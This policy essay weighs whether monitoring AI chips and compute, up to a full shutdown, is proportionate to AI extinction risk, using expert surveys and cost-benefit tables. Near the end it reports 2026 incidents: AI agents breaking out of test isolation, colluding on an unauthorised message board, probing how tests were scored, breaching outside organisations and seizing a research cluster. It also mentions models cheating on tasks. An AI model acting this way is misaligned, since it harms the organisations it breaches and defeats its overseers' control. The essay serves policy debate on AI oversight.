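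Supporters can reply that a legal ban would reduce the need for surveillance, because most scientists obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, the 100-fold reduction in training compute from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take 42 years instead of 4.2. The guess is speculative, and automated research could make it wrong, but the calculation explains why MIRI regards the research ban as essential to a halt lasting decades.

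### Could a limited regime still buy time?

Governments might not need to expand monitoring this far if frontier models continued to require huge clusters. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training computation. The best model near the end of the period used almost 5,000 times as much computation as the best one near the start. Improvements in method that all developers shared were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in computation.

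Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the computation major developers needed for a modest test score fell 50-fold. This study therefore supports a cap as a way to slow the most advanced models, but it also suggests that existing abilities would keep requiring less computation. The study may be out of date, since Epoch AI points to a later year in which models improved although training computation grew little.

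A cap might also slow algorithmic progress, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. But no run in the study exceeded a millionth of MIRI's cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were doing large runs. Under a lasting limit, they might get better at small ones.

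Based on estimates by Ho and colleagues, a cap on training computation without a research ban would cut the pace of AI progress roughly in half. On their scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training computation held constant, they estimate that better methods would still add about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

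If governments monitored only clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and left researchers alone, an unmonitored cluster of 1,000 H100s could still do about 3×10^25 FLOP in a year. If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability fell threefold each year, that cluster could match Grok 4 in a year-long run after about 2.5 years. A model that now needs 100 times Grok 4's computation would remain out of its reach for about 6.7 years, or 4.1 years if the yearly fall were sixfold. If dangerous models are that demanding, this limited monitoring could delay them by several years while intruding much less on privacy.

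Whether several years would be enough depends on how people used them. Some researchers hope to use AI systems to solve the main safety problems within a few years. Scher and colleagues think this might work if a sufficiently cautious developer tried it, but they call it an irresponsible gamble because early systems might be unable to solve the problems or might not be trustworthy enough to try. They want a halt that could last for decades. If the higher estimates of progress are right, the monitoring may not work for even a few years. *The Closing Window*, which cites estimates from 3 to 60 a year, says governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

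## Is the monitoring proportionate to the risk?

Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places apply a proportionality test when a government restricts a right. Judges ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim and could advance it. They also ask whether something less intrusive would work about as well, and finally whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the people affected. American courts use other tests, but these questions make sense for any policy.

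Hardly anyone disputes that preventing a catastrophe is a legitimate aim. The later steps of the proportionality test can give different results for a register of large clusters, tracking of chip sales, checks on what chips are doing, and a full shutdown. The results also depend on how likely the catastrophe is.

### What experts say about the risk

In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A separate group, asked only about this happening because people couldn't control AI, gave a median of 10%. A narrow outcome can't be more likely than a broad one that includes it, so many respondents probably had no firm number in mind. Scher and colleagues cite the survey's finding that 38% of respondents saw at least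 a 10% chance of an outcome at least as bad as extinction.

| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, separate group | October 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | Median 10% |
| AI specialists in a forecasting tournament | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
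| Superforecasters in the same tournament | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 10–25% |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, had them debate the AI specialists for months, but neither side changed the other's views much.

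The estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so averaging them would be meaningless. They were also made before 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers. Some of the people who made them might give higher figures now.

### The case for strict control

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Developers adjust an AI's weights until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, but people then invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reasons to stop people from interfering and the ability to do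 so.

If they are right, the monitoring easily passes the proportionality test. Testing weaker models could not make a superintelligence safe, so no milder measure than preventing its construction would work.

Scher and colleagues don't need that much certainty, because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and wholly inconsistent with how governments manage other dangers, such as nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, aims for less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core suffers serious damage, an accident that would kill far fewer people. Scher and colleagues also point out that developers can't reliably stop users from talking models into forbidden answers or stop models from cheating on tasks, both of which should be easier than controlling a superintelligence.

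The comparison with nuclear power is persuasive about how much risk to tolerate, but engineers calculate reactor risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas the 10% estimate comes from opinions. A government that finds a 10% risk intolerable still has to show that its measure would reduce that risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for extensive surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would want to destroy a city, and governments could stop them only by watching everyone closely. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He doesn't recommend building this now and warns that a tyrant could exploit it, but he thinks some future invention might leave civilisation no other way to survive.

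Bostrom's argument fits AI chips less well than it first appears to. In his example, the ingredients for a nuclear weapon are in every home, while frontier AI needs a huge cluster that only a few companies own. Tracking those clusters is more like guarding uranium. His scenario would become relevant if a gaming computer were enough to train frontier AI. Supporters of monitoring can therefore argue that governments should act while they only have a few data centres to watch.

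### The case against

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, banks and factories adopt new methods slowly. They expect people to keep AI under control by ordinary means such as audits, limited permissions and fail-safes. They worry about accidents and misuse, but prefer to make society more resilient to attacks, whoever built the AI, for example by strengthening computer defences.

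Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting who can build AI would make people less safe. If only a few organisations have the technology, fewer people look for its flaws, and one failure can affect everyone. Enforcement would also have to keep getting tighter as training got cheaper.

Events in 2026 have tested parts of this view. At least one AI company has adopted AI very quickly. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin sees growing evidence that AI could do all AI research as early as 2027. That would weaken the argument from slow adoption, at least for research, but it wouldn't show that hospitals or factories will change as fast, or that the resulting AI would escape control.

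Civil liberties advocates mostly object to the monitoring itself. In 2013 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Privacy International and other groups published principles for communications surveillance, which hundreds of organisations have since endorsed. Under these principles, surveillance needs a judge's approval and public oversight, and governments shouldn't force companies to build it into their systems. Giving inspectors the right to re-run private chatbot conversations would probably violate the principles, though power meters at data centres could probably comply with them.

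These groups have good reason to distrust claims of necessity. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government secretly collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. Officials said for years that the country needed the programme. In 2014 an official oversight board reported that it could not find a single threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

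AI monitoring would be even harder to judge by results. If no catastrophe happened, supporters would credit the monitoring and opponents would say there had never been any danger. A law could partly deal with this by setting an expiry date and making officials prove smaller claims, such as how many missing chips they had found. Freedom Bunker reports a related complaint about Anthropic's proposals for regulation from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He sees the regulator as the plan's single point of failure, because nobody has explained how to control the officials who would hold a kill switch.

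Economists also consider the harm done by delay. About 60 million people die every year, and better AI might help doctors save some of them. Charles Jones of Stanford modelled the trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), assuming that AI raised incomes by 10% a year but carried a 1% annual risk of extinction. Someone who valued every doubling of income equally would continue developing AI for about 40 years. By then, incomes would be more than fifty times higher and the chance of extinction would have reached about one in three. Someone for whom extra income lost its value faster would stop much sooner. If AI also cut death rates, even cautious people would accept much more risk. The model shows that a risk of a few per cent doesn't automatically justify a halt, though it doesn't show that a halt would be wrong.

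### A worked comparison

A measure is worthwhile if

p·e·H > C + q·M

Here p is the chance of catastrophe without the measure, e is the share of that risk the measure removes, and H is the harm a catastrophe would do. On the other side, C is the direct cost, q is the chance of serious abuse, and M is the harm such abuse would do.

Suppose all the figures cover ten years. H is $8,000 trillion if we count only the 8 billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million. American agencies value each life at more than ten times that $1 million.

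For a shutdown, C is mostly the lost benefit of AI. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. World output is about $115 trillion a year, so if the gain built up steadily, a shutdown would cost about $40 trillion over the decade. A compute cap with checks on chip use might cost half as much, because people could keep using existing models. Paying 100,000 inspectors would add only about $0.15 trillion.

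A register might cost $2 billion, or $20,000 a year for each of 10,000 sites, and sales tracking perhaps $5 billion. The values for e, q and M in the table are guesses, chosen to show how the calculation works. (One trillion is a thousand billion.)

| Measure | e | C | q·M | Benefit if p is 10% | Benefit if p is 1% | Benefit if p is 0.1% | Worthwhile if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
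| Register of large clusters | 0.1% | $2 billion | 1% of $100 billion = $1 billion | $800 billion | $80 billion | $8 billion | 0.04% |
| Sales tracking | 0.5% | $5 billion | 5% of $200 billion = $10 billion | $4 trillion | $400 billion | $40 billion | 0.04% |
| Compute cap with chip-use checks | 30% | $20 trillion | 10% of $20 trillion = $2 trillion | $240 trillion | $24 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 0.9% |
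| Full shutdown | 40% | $40 trillion | 5% of $20 trillion = $1 trillion | $320 trillion | $32 trillion | $3.2 trillion | 1.3% |

The register and sales tracking are proportionate at all three levels of risk because they impose so little burden. They would be disproportionate only if they achieved almost nothing, which is possible, since neither stops anyone from training a model. Most of their value comes from letting governments act quickly later.

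Whether the other two measures pass depends heavily on p. The cap passes easily at 10% and fails badly at 0.1%. At 1% it passes narrowly, with a benefit of $24 trillion against a cost of $22 trillion. It would fail if e, the share of the risk it removes, were 25% instead of 30%, and nobody knows e anywhere near that precisely.

The level of risk that would justify a shutdown also depends on what the shutdown would cost. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would probably add only about 1% to American output over ten years. If that held worldwide, a shutdown would cost about $6 trillion and be worthwhile at a risk above 0.2%. But enforcement could add a cost that the table leaves out. If it made a war that killed a billion people one percentage point more likely, that would add $10 trillion.

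A government also has to compare each measure with the next milder one. At a risk of 10%, a shutdown would bring $80 trillion more in benefits than the cap and cost $19 trillion more. At 1%, it would bring only $8 trillion more in benefits for the same extra cost. The shutdown's advantage depends entirely on the assumption that it removes more of the risk, which is plausible while inspectors can't reliably check what chips are doing. If they become able to check this, the extra benefit could disappear.

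The size of the catastrophe can also reverse the result. If the likely disaster were an attack that killed 80 million people, H would be $80 trillion, and the cap would fail even at a risk of 10%.

### Why critics won't let H settle it

Some supporters would also count everyone who might live in the future. If that made H a thousand times larger, the cap would be worthwhile at a risk of about one in 110,000. By this calculation, a large enough H would justify any measure, no matter how harsh it is or how small the risk.

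Critics regard that as a fault in the method. Philosophers call a similar puzzle Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises you an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet, and even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing it over. By the same reasoning, a government could justify putting a camera in every bedroom. The reasoning can also be used against a halt, since there is some tiny chance that a halt would lead to a permanent world tyranny or leave people without the AI they needed to survive a pandemic. Those outcomes would also have an enormous H, and nobody can say which tiny probability is larger.

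Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no earlier cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from, and their success on ordinary questions is weak evidence that they can predict rare events. Even if the risk could be estimated reliably, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still require a law to respect the essence of a right, no matter how much good the law would do.

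These objections are strong against arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but MIRI's argument doesn't. At a 10% risk, both the cap and the shutdown pass the test even if we count only people alive today. Critics therefore have to argue that the risk is much lower than 10%, that the measures wouldn't reduce it much, or that some rights shouldn't give way even at a 10% risk.

### Milder alternatives

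A measure fails the proportionality test if something less intrusive would work about as well. In late 2026 the main alternatives are outside evaluators, audits, incident reporting and voluntary pauses.

Since mid-October, Anthropic has given six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, employee-like access to new Claude models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that requires such evaluators at frontier developers. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with large technology companies, recommends similar steps. Evaluators can learn far more about a developer's work than a power meter can show, and they don't need to know who buys chips. However, they can work only where a company lets them in or the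 law requires it to.

Amodei also wants government agencies or licensed auditors to test models. A regulator could then block any model it considered too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Illinois legislators have taken up outside audits in SB 315. An executive order from June lets developers share models with the federal government before release, but the process is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. An audit before release would come too late if a model could do harm inside the company training it.

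Incident reporting is the least intrusive option. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Wiblin sees signs that more than two thirds of Congress might support a national requirement. The United States and China have also discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Reporting can help prevent later incidents, but it comes too late if the first one is catastrophic.

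Some developers have paused voluntarily. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, though UA.News reports that smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the delay. Anthropic also keeps each new frontier model out of research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work, and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

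Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. A company that stops alone can lose its lead quickly, because the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether competition law would let rivals slow down together.

Amodei considered a legal limit on computation but prefers rules based on what models can do. A developer would need suitable safeguards before training or releasing a model above a given level of ability. OpenAI proposes something similar, with levels based partly on how well a model predicts text. Such rules avoid the weakness Hooker identified in compute caps, and most chip owners would face no monitoring. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this prediction measure differently, so it is hard to compare their models. A rival government would also find a model's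 abilities much harder to verify than the number of chips in a building.

These alternatives could make chip monitoring unnecessary at laboratories that cooperate or that a government can regulate. None would reveal a secret cluster or stop a foreign government from training a model.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*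 (2026), OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Similarly, Anthropic's models breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). UA.News adds that agents from the two companies got into American and Australian government websites.

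Chip controls would have done little to prevent these attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic are well-known companies, so their clusters would already have been on a register, and nobody smuggled the chips. Sensors designed to detect secret training would probably have missed the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were running finished models. A cap introduced in 2026 would not have stopped those models from running. Better isolation, outside evaluators and a duty to report quickly would have addressed the failures much more directly. Ten House members from both parties drew a similar lesson in September, citing escaped agents and asking for faster votes on AI oversight bills.

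The incidents support chip controls less directly. They are evidence that capable agents sometimes do things nobody asked for and that even the richest developers can't always contain them, so a reasonable person might raise p. They also make it riskier to rely on the developers' own precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faulty tests and weak isolation are ordinary engineering failures with ordinary remedies, and the evidence so far fits both readings.

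Wiblin says a swarm of agents took over an OpenAI research cluster and that the public still hasn't heard the full story. If agents can take control of a company's chips, there is a good argument for sensors that don't depend on the company's software. If an agent copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, governments would urgently need to know which clusters could run it. A register would help with that, but an evaluator inside the laboratory might not.

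### Applying the test to each measure

| Measure | Could it reduce the risk? | Would something milder work? | Is it worth the intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | A little by itself, more in an emergency or with a cap | No, since outsiders have located less than half of the world's capacity | Probably, if it covers only large sites |
| Sales tracking | Yes, by making secret clusters harder to build | Not for data-centre chips | Probably for data-centre chips, but not for gaming cards |
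| Chip-use checks | Yes, if there is a cap and the methods work | Perhaps at known laboratories, but not between rival states | Only if the risk is around 1% or more, and less easily for private conversations |
| Full shutdown | Yes, wherever governments can find and close the clusters | Yes, if inspectors can reliably enforce a cap | Only if the risk is high and inspection doesn't work |

The size threshold matters as much as the type of measure. A register starting at 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover mainly big companies and governments. At MIRI's threshold of 16, it would also include university laboratories and small firms, and enforcing it would require more intrusive searches. Those searches are justified only if one thinks clusters that small are dangerous.

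At least two kinds of checks on chip use should be judged separately. Power meters reveal almost nothing about a company's customers, but re-running conversations could expose many people who pose no danger. A government should therefore have to show that meters and limits on connections aren't enough before it inspects the conversations.

A shutdown could intrude least on privacy, because inspectors would have no data to examine, but it would take away services people already use. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could reasonably accept that loss until inspections worked, but someone who agrees with the superforecasters' median of 0.38% could not, at least if a shutdown costs the $40 trillion assumed in the worked comparison.

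### Where governments and laboratories stand

President Trump has opposed binding limits. In September he told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence, his administration's name for AI in general, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). He gives most weight to the economic cost of regulation. His administration is much more willing to control chips abroad. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had agreed to work together against smuggling of sensitive AI technology.

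Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that their bill would also stop all training and modification of systems that took 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had issued safety rules. That threshold is ten times MIRI's, but the bill is stricter about existing models, since MIRI would allow small updates. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Some models already on sale might qualify, and companies would find the ban hard to obey if they couldn't tell what it covered. Their summary mentions export controls but not a chip register.

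Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that one of them, the engineer Swante Scholz, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill has not had a hearing. Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

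Public opinion is closer to the bill's sponsors than to the president. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The pollsters didn't ask whether respondents would accept inspections to slow it down.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. No recent statement from Anthropic or OpenAI goes as far as Yudkowsky does. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks developers can build it safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also says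 it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Casar replied to Amodei that slowing down isn't enough (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Common Dreams, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagrees with the laboratories and sees no need for a slowdown, which would reduce his company's chip sales.

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency as reporting that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. American officials say the two leaders agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. As reported, the understanding does not include a cap on computation or inspections of each other's data centres.
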